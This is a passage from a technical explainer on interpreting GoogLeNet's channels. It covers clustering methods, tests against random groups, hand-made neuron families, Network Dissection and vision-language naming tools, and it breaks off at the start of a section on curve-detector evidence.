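The list of numbers in step 1 can describe a kernel's weights, when its channel is active, or how the channel affects the network's output. The same channels can fall into different clusters depending on which description is used. In the example below, channels X, Y and Z take input from three earlier channels, P, Q and R. P and Q happen to give equal values on all four photographs.

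| Channel | Weights on P, Q, R | Activations on four photographs | Effect on the "dog" and "cat" scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | +1, 0 |
| Y | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0, +1 |
| Z | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | +1, 0 |

By their weights, all three channels are unrelated. By their activations, X and Y belong together. By their effects, X belongs with Z.

Raw weights are the simplest description of a kernel because they require no photographs, but they work poorly in GoogLeNet's inception modules. In mixed3a, a kernel on the plain 1×1 branch has 192 weights and a 5×5 kernel has 400, and the two have different input channels, so an algorithm can't compare their weights directly. Expanded weights would give them common inputs but ignore the ReLUs in between.

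Comparing raw weights can miss the similarity between rotated kernels even when they have the same format. The first section's toy kernel detects a vertical edge. Rotating it by 90 degrees gives a kernel that detects a horizontal edge, and the cosine between the two lists of weights is 0. Reversing every sign in the original kernel gives one that detects the opposite vertical edge, with a cosine of −1. A person would call all three kernels edge detectors, but judged by their raw weights they are either unrelated or opposite.

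Depthwise kernels suit this approach better, because each reads a single channel and is just a small grid. An autoencoder that compressed each kernel into one number separated nearly all the depthwise kernels in several networks, at every depth, into eight main classes. These classes describe only spatial patterns, and the typical ones resemble a difference of Gaussians (a narrow bell curve minus a wide one) and its derivatives.

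### Clustering channels or clustering image patches

A layer's activations form a table with a column for each channel and a row for each position in each photograph. For mixed3a, one photograph produces 784 rows and 256 columns. Clustering the columns groups channels, while clustering the rows groups patches of photographs that the layer represents in similar ways. Both kinds of cluster can look much alike when displayed as pictures with a shared theme, but only the clusters of columns are groups of kernels.

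NeuroCartography, an interactive system from 2021, groups GoogLeNet's channels by the concept they seem to detect, so channels for the faces of different dog breeds can end up in the same group. This corresponds to grouping the table's columns.

*Exploiting Local Features from Deep Networks for Image Retrieval* (2015) clustered rows from GoogLeNet's mixed3a and mixed5b, and printed each cluster as a line of real image patches. Each patch shows only the centre of the much larger region that affects the activations, so it can leave out what made two positions similar. This is a greater risk in mixed5b, where the receptive field covers the whole image.

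TopoAct, also from 2021, clusters rows of GoogLeNet's activations and draws the clusters as a graph, linking any two that share members. A chain of links can show one kind of content gradually changing into another, which separate lines of patches would hide. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, a 2019 Distill article, arranges GoogLeNet's rows on a plane with similar ones close together. It then divides the plane into a grid, averages the rows in each cell and optimises an image for each average. The grid lines are evenly spaced regardless of where the natural groups end, so a cell can average two kinds of content, and a single kind can spread over many cells.

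### When similar channels have different effects

Lange, Rolnick and Kording tested how much the choice of description matters. In *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022), they trained more than 300 fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and clustered the units of each layer by several measures of similarity. Two of the basic measures are "upstream", meaning that they look at how inputs drive the units:

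- how strongly the activations of two units vary together across images;
- whether small changes to the same pixels affect both units.

The other two are "downstream" and look at what the units do to the output:

- whether changing the two units moves the class scores in the same way;
- whether one unit's effect on the training loss depends on the other unit.

Each measure also has a version that adjusts for scale, which makes eight in all. For each, an algorithm looked for the clusters with the highest modularity score:

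Q = Σ (wₖ − tₖ²), summed over all clusters k

Here wₖ is the share of all similarity that lies between members of cluster k, and tₖ is the total share that belongs to its members, including their similarity to units outside the cluster. For example, if four units have a similarity of 0.9 between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4, and 0.1 for every other pair, the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4} give Q = 2 × (0.41 − 0.25) = 0.32. One big cluster gives 0, and four clusters of one unit give −0.25. The score alone therefore determines the number of clusters, which was rarely more than six in layers of 64 units.

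The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, as did the downstream ones, but the two families agreed very little. Lange and colleagues had expected all eight measures to give similar clusters. Because many different clusterings might have been almost equally good, they also checked whether clusters found with one measure scored well on another. This confirmed the split between the families, which persisted in wider and deeper networks.

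Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, whereas the upstream measures agreed only after training. Training also slightly increased the agreement between the two families. Digit classification may not require well-separated parts, and Lange and colleagues think the families could agree better in larger networks with more structured tasks. GoogLeNet is an obvious candidate, but their experiments don't show whether the families would agree better there.

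There is some evidence from VGG-16, a larger network. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) clustered channels in a late layer by the similarity of their activations, and found several with very similar activations that the network uses differently in its predictions. For a photograph of a laptop, the paper shows maps of where each channel is active alongside maps of where it contributes to the prediction. It also chooses example photographs by how much a channel contributes to the prediction, rather than by activation as most displays do, so its examples can reveal a difference that the highest activations would miss.

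Clustering by effect is easiest in networks that produce images, because each channel's effect is then also an image. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018) mapped which parts of the output image each channel influences. It then reduced these maps to a few template patterns using non-negative matrix factorisation, the method used earlier to compress kernel slices into three colours. Each channel joined the cluster whose template contributed most to its map. GoogLeNet outputs 1,000 class scores, so the equivalent description of a channel would be 1,000 changes in score, too many to read at a glance.

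Activations are probably the best basis for grouping GoogLeNet's kernels in a display if the question is what each group responds to. Showing that a group also works as a unit inside the network requires evidence about its effects.

### Choosing the representatives

A common choice of representative is the medoid, the member with the highest average similarity to the others. For kernels A, B and C from before, the averages are 0.75, 0.85 and 0.70, so B represents the cluster. B is a fair choice, but its image shows little of how A and C, the least similar pair, differ. Printing A and C next to B would take two more pictures and show the range of the cluster.

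Some clusters have no central member. Suppose twelve channels detect curves at angles 30 degrees apart, covering the full circle. By symmetry, each channel has the same average similarity to the others. The algorithm still has to choose one, and if it chooses the channel for curves that open to the left, a reader who sees only that channel's image may conclude that the whole group detects such curves.

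Choosing the strongest member can mislead, because a high activation can reflect only the scale that the channel happened to acquire in training. If we double a channel's weights and its constant, its activation doubles on every image. If we also halve the weights that later channels give it, the network computes exactly what it did before, because the ReLU passes doubled positive values through unchanged. Comparing each channel's activation with its own usual range would avoid this problem but favour channels that respond rarely and sharply.

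The remaining option is to make one picture for the whole group. Averaging the members' pictures is risky, since the toy kernel and its reversed copy average to plain grey. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by flipping the sign of any picture that pointed away from the rest of its group before averaging. They used a small network that took two half-width digits side by side and output the last digit of their sum. Each unit's picture showed the correlation between that unit's activation and each input pixel. After the flips, almost all the first-layer group pictures favoured one half of the image. Pictures from random groups of the same size did so less clearly.

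Alternatively, a single image can be optimised to activate all the members. This avoids cancellation, but if the members respond to different things, the result can be a blend, like the earlier one of a clock and a cauliflower. The blend looks like a shared theme, even though each member may respond to only one part of it. A group image is therefore most useful when shown next to images of individual members.

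### True groups against random groups

People can find a theme in almost any set of pictures, so one test is to compare the clusters with random groups. Hod and colleagues did this with group images, using networks other than GoogLeNet, including VGG-16 and VGG-19 trained on ImageNet.

Hod and colleagues treated each channel as a point in a graph and linked the points in one of two ways. The weight-based version linked channels in neighbouring layers, with a strength equal to the sum of the absolute weights in the kernel slice between them. The activation-based version linked channels whose activations rose and fell together across images. An algorithm then divided each graph into clusters, 32 for the ImageNet networks and 16 for the smaller ones, so that most of the strong links ran within clusters. Clusters could span several layers, so the researchers split each one by layer to get the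 groups they tested.

For each group of kernels, they drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They optimised one image per group to maximise the sum of the kernels' absolute activations before the ReLU, and used the final sum as the group's score. If a single image can drive a whole group strongly, the kernels in it probably respond to related things.

Two figures summarise the comparison. The Fisher statistic shows whether unusually many groups rank near the top among their random counterparts. A group that beats all 19 adds about 3.7 to the average, one in the middle adds about 0.7, and chance gives 0.98 overall. The effect measure compares the typical true group with the average random one:

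2x / (x + μ)

Here x is the true group's score and μ is the mean score of its random counterparts, so 1 means no difference. The table gives both figures for the version that clusters each layer separately.

| Network and training images | Weights: Fisher | Weights: effect | Activations: Fisher | Activations: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.21 | 1.024 | 1.36 | 1.026 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.02 | 1.004 | 1.05 | 0.925 |
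| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 1.013 | 2.67 | 1.379 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.90 | 1.076 | 1.85 | 1.056 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 2.23 | 1.099 | 2.01 | 1.081 |

In the ImageNet networks, the true groups scored roughly 12% to 22% higher than random groups. In the VGG network trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, activation-based groups scored about twice as high as random ones, while weight-based groups scored about the same as random ones.

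The activation-based result is partly circular, because channels that are active together on photographs are likely to be active together on an optimised image too. Weight-based clustering uses no images, so its success in VGG-16 and VGG-19 is stronger evidence that the groups share something.

Hod and colleagues also ran the group images through the networks to see whether the networks associated them with particular classes. In most cases, the association was no stronger than for the images for random groups. The members of a cluster therefore seem to share visual features that many classes use, so there is probably not a separate cluster for each kind of object.

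In another test, an unusually large number of true groups damaged accuracy more when removed than random groups did, but this didn't always hold on average. For weight-based clusters drawn from across the whole CIFAR-10 network, the accuracy test gave a Fisher statistic of 1.50 but an effect measure of 0.68. Some groups were unusually important, while the typical one mattered less than a random group. A paper that printed only its best clusters would give a very different impression.

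The group images are poorly suited to display. Hod and colleagues optimised them for 100 steps on ordinary pixels, whereas the 2017 recipe used 2,560 steps on waves, so noise probably accounts for part of each score. The objective also rewards strongly negative values, although the ReLU would turn them into 0. These problems don't make the comparison with random groups unfair, since all the groups went through the same process, but a high score doesn't guarantee a readable picture. Hod and colleagues present their method as a way of finding groups worth studying and say that it can't identify what a group does.

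### Clusters of near-copies

A group can also be coherent simply because its members are almost the same. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that the network can't rely on any one of them, encourages this. It raised the modularity score more than any other technique Lange and colleagues tried, apparently because units within each cluster became near-copies of one another. They had predicted that dropout would blur the clusters.

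Clusters used for pruning should contain near-copies, but near-copies add little for someone who wants to know how a layer works, since a reader learns no more from a cluster of eight copies than from one of them.

Hod and colleagues argue that copies don't explain all of their results. Weight-based clustering should be worse at finding copies than activation-based clustering, yet its groups did about as well overall. They also retrained the CIFAR-10 network without dropout or a penalty on large weights, and report that this often made the groups more important and coherent.

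That second argument is hard to assess because the paper's tables give identical figures for the accuracy test and the image test on the retrained networks. One set is probably a copying error. If the figures for the image test are right, the advantage of activation-based groups over random ones fell from about double to less than 15%, which would suggest that near-copies had produced most of the original advantage.

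### Rotated copies and the curve family

People who grouped GoogLeNet's early channels by hand put curve detectors at all angles into one family. An algorithm that compares activations is unlikely to do this, because curves that open upwards and curves that open to the left rarely occur at the same position.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) uses a group crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns from rotated and reflected versions of each image together, so each learned feature includes how it changes as the image turns. When the paper plotted the features of mixed3b on a plane, with similar ones close together, they formed clusters that largely matched the families people had proposed. An ordinary sparse autoencoder for the same layer showed some order within families, such as the curves, but much less distinct borders between families.

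Part of this difference may come from how the maps were made. The crosscoder's map started from a distance measure designed for its features, while the ordinary autoencoder's map used cosine similarity throughout. A fairer test would also give the autoencoder a distance that allows for rotation. Agreement with the hand-made families is encouraging, but the people who proposed those families were also looking for rotated copies, so the two groupings share an assumption.

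*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) avoids clustering the curve detectors. Its autoencoder gives each feature a block of several directions, while an ordinary autoencoder gives each feature one. In a test on artificial curves at every angle, one block covered all the angles, while each single channel and each direction from Gorton's type of autoencoder responded only within a narrow range.

A block also explains why some curve-detecting channels in the hand-made analysis repeat their response after half a turn. The paper traces this to a part of the block that varies like cos 2θ, where θ is the angle of the curve, so it has the same value at 30 and 210 degrees. A block also suggests displaying a strip of images that runs once round the circle, which would be better than any single representative. The strip would show that the angle varies within the group, and nobody would have to decide which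 curve is typical.

### Groups that come with the architecture

GoogLeNet's inception modules already divide their channels into four branches, so grouping channels by branch requires no choice of similarity measure or clustering algorithm. In earlier work that Gorton cites, Voss and colleagues found the curve detectors of mixed3b concentrated in its 5×5 branch. Because the branch sizes are fixed, readers can calculate how likely such a concentration is by chance. The 5×5 branch has 96 of the layer's 480 channels, so a random set of ten channels would have about two there.

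Bozoukov looked for the same effect in the later layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e, and reports that branches with the same kernel size tend to specialise in similar things across these layers. On a map of the directions his autoencoder learned for the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c, the directions for animals seem to form their own continuous region.

However, many ImageNet categories are animals, so any branch would probably contain many animal directions. To show specialisation, one would have to compare the share of animal directions in every branch. The maps are even weaker evidence, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can create gaps and continuous shapes that the original points don't have.

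### Stability and members nobody chose

Clusters that reflect the network should still appear after small changes to the procedure. *FlowGenesis* (2026), a paper on networks that add and remove units during training, divides its examples into two halves. It finds up to five clusters from the correlations in one half, then plots the correlations from the other half with the units in the same order. If the clusters are real, the plot shows the same blocks of high correlation as the first half. This guards against flukes in the choice of examples, but it would not reveal a biased similarity measure.

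The number of clusters also needs checking. Hod and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with 8, 12 and 16 clusters and found their conclusions broadly unchanged. On the image test, the activation-based groups were stable when clustered layer by layer, with effect measures of 1.36, 1.36 and 1.38. The weight-based clusters drawn across the whole network were less stable. Their effect measure fell from 1.01 to 0.96 and then 0.87, so a typical group went from no different from random to worse than random. If a display of GoogLeNet shows 20 clusters for a layer, for example, readers should check whether the same themes appear with 15 or 30.

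A reader also needs to see some members chosen at random. Suppose a cluster has 20 channels, of which 15 detect curves and 5 detect something else. The three most central members will probably all be curve detectors, so the cluster will look pure. Three members drawn at random would include at least one channel that doesn't detect curves 60% of the time, and six would 87% of the time. Gorton applies the same principle to single features by sampling photographs from every level of activation.

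A cluster display could show randomly chosen members of the cluster in a separate row under the hand-picked ones, with a random group of kernels from the same layer below that. If readers who don't know which group is which find equally good themes in the random group, the cluster's name has little support.

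## Naming what the first five layers detect

In a 2020 Distill article on GoogLeNet's early vision, Olah and colleagues produced the most detailed grouping of the network's early channels. They sorted the 1,056 channels of the first five layers by hand into neuron families, groups of channels that seem to detect variants of one pattern. The article grew out of Olah's attempt to think at least briefly about every channel in the network.

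Olah and colleagues compare this sorting to the story that Mendeleev discovered the periodic table by writing the elements on cards and rearranging them. Some historians doubt that the cards existed, but sorting can still be useful before anyone has a theory to justify the categories. Olah and colleagues call their families ad hoc and suspect that some are real groupings, while many others are merely convenient or uncertain. The families' main purpose is to help researchers find their way around.

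### The families, layer by layer

Most of conv2d0's 64 kernels are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, the two families that its printed kernels show. *Distill*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter item about the article, gives their combined share as 85%, or about 54 kernels.

In conv2d1, the typical new family is the complex Gabor, named after the "complex cells" of neuroscience. It responds to edges and stripes at one angle, but unlike a simple Gabor filter it hardly depends on their exact position or on which side is dark. Suppose a kernel with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) reads a row of four striped pixels, written as departures from mid-grey:

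| Stripes | Kernel | Reversed kernel | Sum after the ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1 | −4 | 4 | 4 |

Each kernel alone detects only one of the two rows. A conv2d1 channel that adds their outputs gives 4 for both, so it detects the stripes in either position. Complex Gabors in GoogLeNet combine several Gabor filters at similar angles in this way, including pairs of opposite sign. The max-pooling between the two layers probably helps too, because it passes on the largest value in a small window regardless of its position. Conv2d1 also has colour-contrast detectors that tolerate more variation, channels for coarser patterns, and Gabor-like channels that respond to a wider range of angles.

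Conv2d2 has 3×3 kernels, so it can detect spatial arrangements of these patterns. About a quarter of its 192 channels are line detectors, which respond more strongly to a single long line than to a patch of parallel stripes. The layer also has detectors for corners and tiny curves, and one detector for very small circles. In the optimised images, the curves consist of short Gabor-like segments. These names are approximate, because the channels respond moderately to incomplete versions of their pattern. For example, a small curve can partly activate a line detector if it touches the line at a suitable angle. Other channels in conv2d2 respond to hatching, to fine or coarse texture, or to a spot of one colour surrounded by another.

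The variety of features increases sharply in mixed3a. Besides curve detectors and the high-low frequency detectors described earlier, the layer has channels for small circles and eyes, which combine the curves and circles of conv2d2. It also has the first black-and-white detectors, which compare colour with its absence rather than with its rough complement, as earlier colour channels do. Nearly all their large weights are negative. For example, a unit with a constant of 3 and a weight of −1 on each of several colour channels would output 3 on a grey patch and 0 once those channels add up to 3 or more. Olah and colleagues suggest that these detectors help the network recognise greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others.

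Mixed3b contains the boundary detectors, which combine differences in texture and colour with ordinary edges. Another group builds on curves and detects circles, spirals, S-shapes and "evolutes", the article's word for curves that face away from the middle. Fur detectors combine simpler fur textures from mixed3a to detect fur that converges, like hair at a parting. The layer also has crude detectors for very small heads.

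It also has many channels that Olah and colleagues found frustrating to describe. Some seem to be partway to detecting a particular animal part, but still respond to many other things. They are too complex for a name like "curve" and not specific enough for a name like "ear".

### The evidence behind a name

Olah and colleagues based the names on each channel's optimised image and dataset examples, the weights that connect it to the previous layer, and how the next layer uses it. In the article's diagrams, readers can click on a channel to see the 50 channels in each neighbouring layer most strongly connected to it. This lets them check whether the authors picked only the connections that suit the name. The ranking uses the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so an input that strongly lowers the channel's activation ranks as high as one that strongly raises it.

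The triangle detectors of mixed3a show why outgoing weights matter when naming a channel. Their optimised images show triangles, and their inputs are line detectors in suitable positions, so "triangle" describes what they respond to most strongly. But later channels often use them simply to detect several edges at once, or combine them with many other channels to find convex boundaries, so the name would mislead anyone who expected later layers to detect triangular objects.

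Photographs and optimised images can also suggest different names. The captions in *Feature Visualization* give four examples from mixed4a, the layer after the ones in the taxonomy:

| Channel | Suggested by the photographs | Suggested by the optimised image |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Baseball | Stripes |
| 240 | Animal faces | Snouts |
| 453 | Clouds | Fluffiness |
| 492 | Buildings | Sky |

In each case, the two things often appear together in photographs. The optimised image is better evidence of what raises the activation, but "stripes" may be too broad if the channel doesn't respond to a zebra's stripes. Photographs of striped things other than baseballs would help check this.

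The amount of evidence behind each name varies greatly from channel to channel. A list of names hides this difference, so a hurried guess looks as reliable as the result of months of work. *Curve Detectors* is a whole article about one family, while many other channels got only a few minutes of attention. This is understandable, since even five minutes on each of the 1,056 channels would take 88 hours.

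Olah and colleagues leave open whether the families reflect how the network is organised or only how people like to sort pictures. The curve family now has some independent support from the block of directions in *Structuring Sparsity* that covers curves at every angle. The block also contains a part that repeats after a third of a turn, which would be hard to guess from a list of curve detectors. However, *Structuring Sparsity* chose this family because the answer seemed to be known already, so the result doesn't support the more doubtful categories.

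### An image as a variable name

Olah and colleagues label a channel in their diagrams with its optimised image, because few people can remember what hundreds of channel numbers stand for. They compare the image to a variable name in a program, and don't claim that it captures everything the channel does.

A variable's name has no effect on what a program computes, so a variable called "total" might hold an average. To be sure what it holds, a reader has to check the code that sets it and the code that uses it. The equivalent for a channel is to check its incoming and outgoing weights and measure its activation on images.

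The comparison is slightly too favourable, because a programmer usually knows what a variable is for when naming it, whereas people name a channel after training has set its weights. Naming channels is more like inventing names for the variables in a compiled program, where each name is a guess until someone tests it.

An author who labels a channel with an image instead of a word can put off deciding what the channel detects. The image for the fur channel in mixed4a could appear in a diagram before anyone had decided between "dog head" and "fur". But to explain the diagram in a sentence, the author has to choose a word, and readers will probably remember that word better than the warning that came with the image.

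Some of the Distill articles also use the images as evidence of what channels don't respond to. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, for example, argues that if its channels were also sensitive to other patterns, images optimised with a diversity term would have shown signs of them. This claim is much stronger than a label requires, because it depends on the search having found every kind of image that activates the channels.

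### From the names of channels to the name of a layer

A common summary of GoogLeNet describes each stage in one word. Google's 2017 announcement of *Feature Visualization* describes the network as starting with edges, then building textures from edges, patterns from textures, and parts of objects from patterns. The accompanying image grids are labelled "Edges", "Textures", "Patterns", "Parts" and "Objects".

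This summary is easy to remember and roughly right about the trend, but naming a whole layer from its channels' names requires deciding which channels are typical and ignoring the rest. The table compares the appendix to *Feature Visualization* with the families that Olah and colleagues described three years later.

| Layer | Description in 2017 | Families described in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | Textures | Curves, small circles, eyes, triangles, black and white, high-low frequency |
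| mixed3b | More complex but still very local textures | Boundaries, circles, spirals, S-shapes, fur, eyes, small heads |

The label "textures" fits fur, but not a boundary between two objects, a spiral or a head. It leaves out the boundary detectors, which the 2020 article describes as the apparent purpose of the high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a. It also obscures the variety within mixed3b, which has both simple colour detectors and channels for eyes.

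The visualisation method may partly explain the 2017 label. The appendix mostly shows images optimised for a whole channel, which in early layers repeat one small motif many times. Repeated spirals or eyes look like a texture even if each position detects a definite shape. An image optimised for a single position would show the motif once, and might have led to a different label for the layer.

The order of the labels can also be misleading. Texture detectors already appear in conv2d2, alongside the line detectors, and are still present in mixed4e, where the appendix mentions complex textures such as ice cream, bread and cauliflower. Detectors for object boundaries, which are a kind of edge, first appear in mixed3b, after the network has detected the textures on either side. A layer's label is therefore best read as a description of what is new in that layer, rather than of what most of its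 channels do.

The summary of the layers as a sequence from edges to objects fails at the end of the network, where it would lead a reader to expect the clearest objects. According to the appendix, images for mixed5a are harder to interpret, although they often show something quite specific, such as candles or traffic lights. Most images for mixed5b, the last layer before the classifier, are "nonsensical collages", and the channels no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas.

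Even the label "edges" can overstate what a layer detects. In VGG and ResNet networks, a unit's response to an edge often depends on the edge's colours, so a channel that responds to a dark-blue edge on yellow may miss the same outline in red and green. A more informative summary of a layer would give the share of channels in each family, as in "about a quarter of conv2d2's channels are line detectors", and the share that nobody could name.

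### Matching channels to labelled concepts

Naming channels by hand is slow, and the names depend on who chooses them. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead used a program to choose names from a fixed list. Its dataset, Broden, combines several image collections and covers 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. For most of these, people had marked exactly which pixels show the concept.

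For each channel, the program finds the level that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole dataset. It enlarges the channel's activation map to the size of the image and marks every pixel above that level. It then compares the marked area M with the area L that shows a given concept:

overlap = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M, L or both)

The program adds up the pixels over all the relevant images before dividing. A channel counts as a detector if its overlap with at least one concept is above 0.04, and it takes the name of the concept with the largest overlap.

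Channel 372 of mixed3b shows how this can go wrong. Its best match was "cat", but according to Olah and colleagues it appears to detect whiskers that point to the left. Such a match is unsurprising. Suppose a cat covers 3,000 pixels in each photograph, and the channel is active on 200 pixels, 150 of them on the cat's whiskers. The overlap with "cat" is 150 / 3,050, or 4.9%, which is above the threshold even though the channel is inactive on 95% of the cat.

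Broden also lacks labels for position. When Bau and colleagues merged the labels from different collections, they dropped words such as "left" and "front", so a pixel on a "left front cat leg" is labelled only as "cat" and "leg" (and with a colour). Many of GoogLeNet's early families consist of one pattern at different angles, a kind of difference that Broden's labels leave out. Olah and colleagues found the same problem elsewhere in mixed3b, where channels that looked like detectors for curves, boundaries or eyes had weak matches to objects that such an early layer seems unlikely to detect.

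Because the activation level is fixed, a channel can also fail the test for a common concept even if every pixel it marks shows that concept. If grey covers 20% of all pixels and a channel's marked area covers 0.5%, the overlap can't exceed 0.5 / 20, or 2.5%, which is too low to pass.

Bau and colleagues had paid online raters check the names for a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. For each channel, the raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of them. The comparison covers only channels where raters had agreed with an earlier name written by a person. A second group rated those human names again.

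| AlexNet layer | Channels compared | Human names rated as descriptive | Automatic names rated as descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic names were worst in the first layer, where Broden's colour and texture labels often included no suitable word. The comparison somewhat favours the human names, because raters had already approved them once. But raters still scored those names lower in the early layers than in conv5, so people also agree less about shapes and textures than about objects.

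Some disagreements between the program and people are hard to call errors. For one conv4 channel, the program chose "crosswalk" and a person wrote "horizontal lines". For another, the program chose "chequered" and the person wrote "windows". The program gave the more concrete name in the first case and the person did in the second, so neither one's names are consistently closer to the pattern.

The method is more useful for comparing whole layers, because it applies the same rule to every channel. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's conv5 with random mixtures of them, chosen so that the rest of the network could recover the originals exactly. The number of different concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%, although the layer still contained the same information. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version, also concludes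 that channels are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of arbitrary directions. These results support naming channels, but they don't show that any particular name is right.

Bau and colleagues used versions of GoogLeNet trained on places as well as the usual ImageNet version. In mixed4e of a version trained on places, channel 225 responded to both horses and dogs, and channel 759 to both white ellipsoids and jet aircraft. Since the program keeps only the best match, the name it gives each of these channels leaves out one of the two things the channel responds to.

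### Names from vision-language models

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) traces how later methods replaced the fixed list with models trained on images and text together. CLIP-Dissect and FALCON use models such as CLIP, which can score how well any phrase fits an image, so nobody has to mark pixels by hand. Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models to write a description from the images that activate a channel most. Another method splits a channel's range of activations into five parts and describes each one, which could show that a name holds only for the strongest responses.

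The simplest approach is to show a model the top images and ask what they have in common. *NeurFlow* (2025) does this by prompting the model to act as an image captioner and cover both simple and complex features. For a channel like 372, the top images would presumably show cats, so the model could easily repeat Network Dissection's mistake. *NeurFlow* also uses a second prompt to have the model describe how a group of channels forms from groups in the preceding layers, which brings in some of the evidence from connections that Olah and colleagues used by hand.

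Contrasting examples are another possible remedy. If photographs of dogs on lawns activate a channel strongly and photographs of empty lawns don't, showing a model both sets may keep it from including "grass" in the name. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether such examples improve the names that vision-language models propose. It compares two generations of one model family at three sizes, from 8 to 38 billion parameters, and includes a case study on skin lesions. The convolutional channels come from a late stage of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and the method averages each channel over all positions. This suits channels that detect objects, but averaging discards where in the image a channel was active, which matters more for boundaries and curves.

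*LINE* (2026) uses a language model to revise its proposed names over several rounds, without extra training. MAIA lets a language model run experiments. It can look at images that strongly activate a channel, generate new images or edit existing ones, and check how the channel responds. In principle, it could remove the whiskers from a photograph of a cat and see whether channel 372's activation falls.

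*AnyBottle* (2026) prompts an open version of MAIA with a channel's four highest activations and a summary of the four images, written by another model. The agent then runs experiments, and if it hasn't given a final answer after 25 rounds, it receives a new prompt to give one. The answer is a description and a short label. If the channel responds to several distinct things, the agent should join them with "OR", so a good answer for channel 55 of mixed4e might be "cats OR foxes OR cars".

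Four images are a small sample for a channel like that. If 70% of its top photographs show cats and 30% show cars, four chosen at random would all show cats 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The experiments could still reveal that the channel responds to cars, but only if the agent thinks to try something so unrelated to its starting evidence.

### Scoring the names

A fluent description can be wrong, so the name needs a test that doesn't depend on how convincing it sounds. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses an image generator. For each name k in a set of candidates, the generator makes several images of k, and the program calculates the channel's average activation on them, a(k). The score is

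score(k) = (a(k) − lowest a) / (highest a − lowest a)

where the lowest and highest values are taken over all the candidates. Here is a made-up example for a whisker detector:

| Candidate | Average activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 6 | 1 |
| Cat | 4 | 0.6 |
| Curve | 2 | 0.2 |
| Lawn | 1 | 0 |

If "whiskers" weren't among the candidates, "cat" would get a score of 1. A score of 1 therefore means only that no other candidate did better. The scores also depend on the generator. If it draws a whole cat whenever the prompt mentions whiskers, the two names will get nearly the same score.

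The score also doesn't account for anything a name leaves out. Images of cats should strongly activate channel 55, so "cat" could score well even though the channel also responds to cars. Judging a name only by the channel's top images leaves out images that fit the name but don't strongly activate the channel. Suppose 500 of 10,000 photographs show cats, and a channel responds strongly to 100 photographs, of which 60 show cats. Raters who see only the strongest examples may approve "cat detector", yet the channel misses 440 of the 500 cats, and 40 of its 100 strong responses are to something else. Channels of GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that researchers had described as object detectors have turned out to have both faults.

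A fairer test also includes photographs that activate the channel weakly or not at all. *Beyond Top Activations* develops crowdsourced tests of this kind. The automatic test by Chiaburu and colleagues, described earlier, also includes random photographs.

The 2025 and 2026 results don't yet give a clear ranking of the naming methods, because the papers don't all use the same test. SemanticLens's scores depend on its image generator and its candidates. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* uses SigLIP, another model trained on images and captions, to score names proposed by a vision-language model. If both models were trained on similar captions, they may miss the same details. Captions are more likely to mention a cat than the direction of its whiskers, so agreement between two such models would be weak evidence for a name in mixed3b.

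A researcher could easily test channel 372 directly by cropping a photograph to the whiskers on one side of a cat's face and comparing the channel's activation on the crop with its activation on the mirror image. One version should activate the channel much more than the other if it detects whiskers that point left, but mirroring should make little difference if it detects cats.

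## Testing the name "curve detector"

Researchers have tested the name "curve detector" far more thoroughly than the others. They gave it to ten channels in mixed3b because these respond to curved lines and borders with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. A unit in this layer takes input from an area at most 91 pixels across, which covers only about a quarter of a circle that size.

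The Distill team chose to study curve detectors because they fall between edge detectors in early layers, which few researchers question, and detectors for ears or faces, which are more controversial. Curves are also easy to draw, which makes controlled experiments possible. The team expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months.

*Curve Detectors* separates four claims that the name can imply. The first is that curves themselves cause the channel's response, rather than something that often appears with them. The second is that the channel responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. The third is that it does not also respond to something unrelated. The fourth is that the ten channels together cover every angle. A channel that responded to both curves and cats could satisfy the first two claims but not the third.

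In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues offer seven lines of evidence. The right-hand column gives a result that would have counted against the name.

| Evidence | Result that would have counted against the name |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | Images without curves, or several unrelated kinds of image |
| Photographs | Strong responses to photographs without curves |
| Drawn curves | Little response to a plain curve on its own |
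| Rotated photographs | No other channel responding when one stops |
| Weights from earlier channels | Large weights from channels unrelated to curves |
| Use in later layers | Later channels using the detectors for something other than curves |
| Hand-written replacement | A circuit that follows the description but behaves differently |

### Optimised images and photographs

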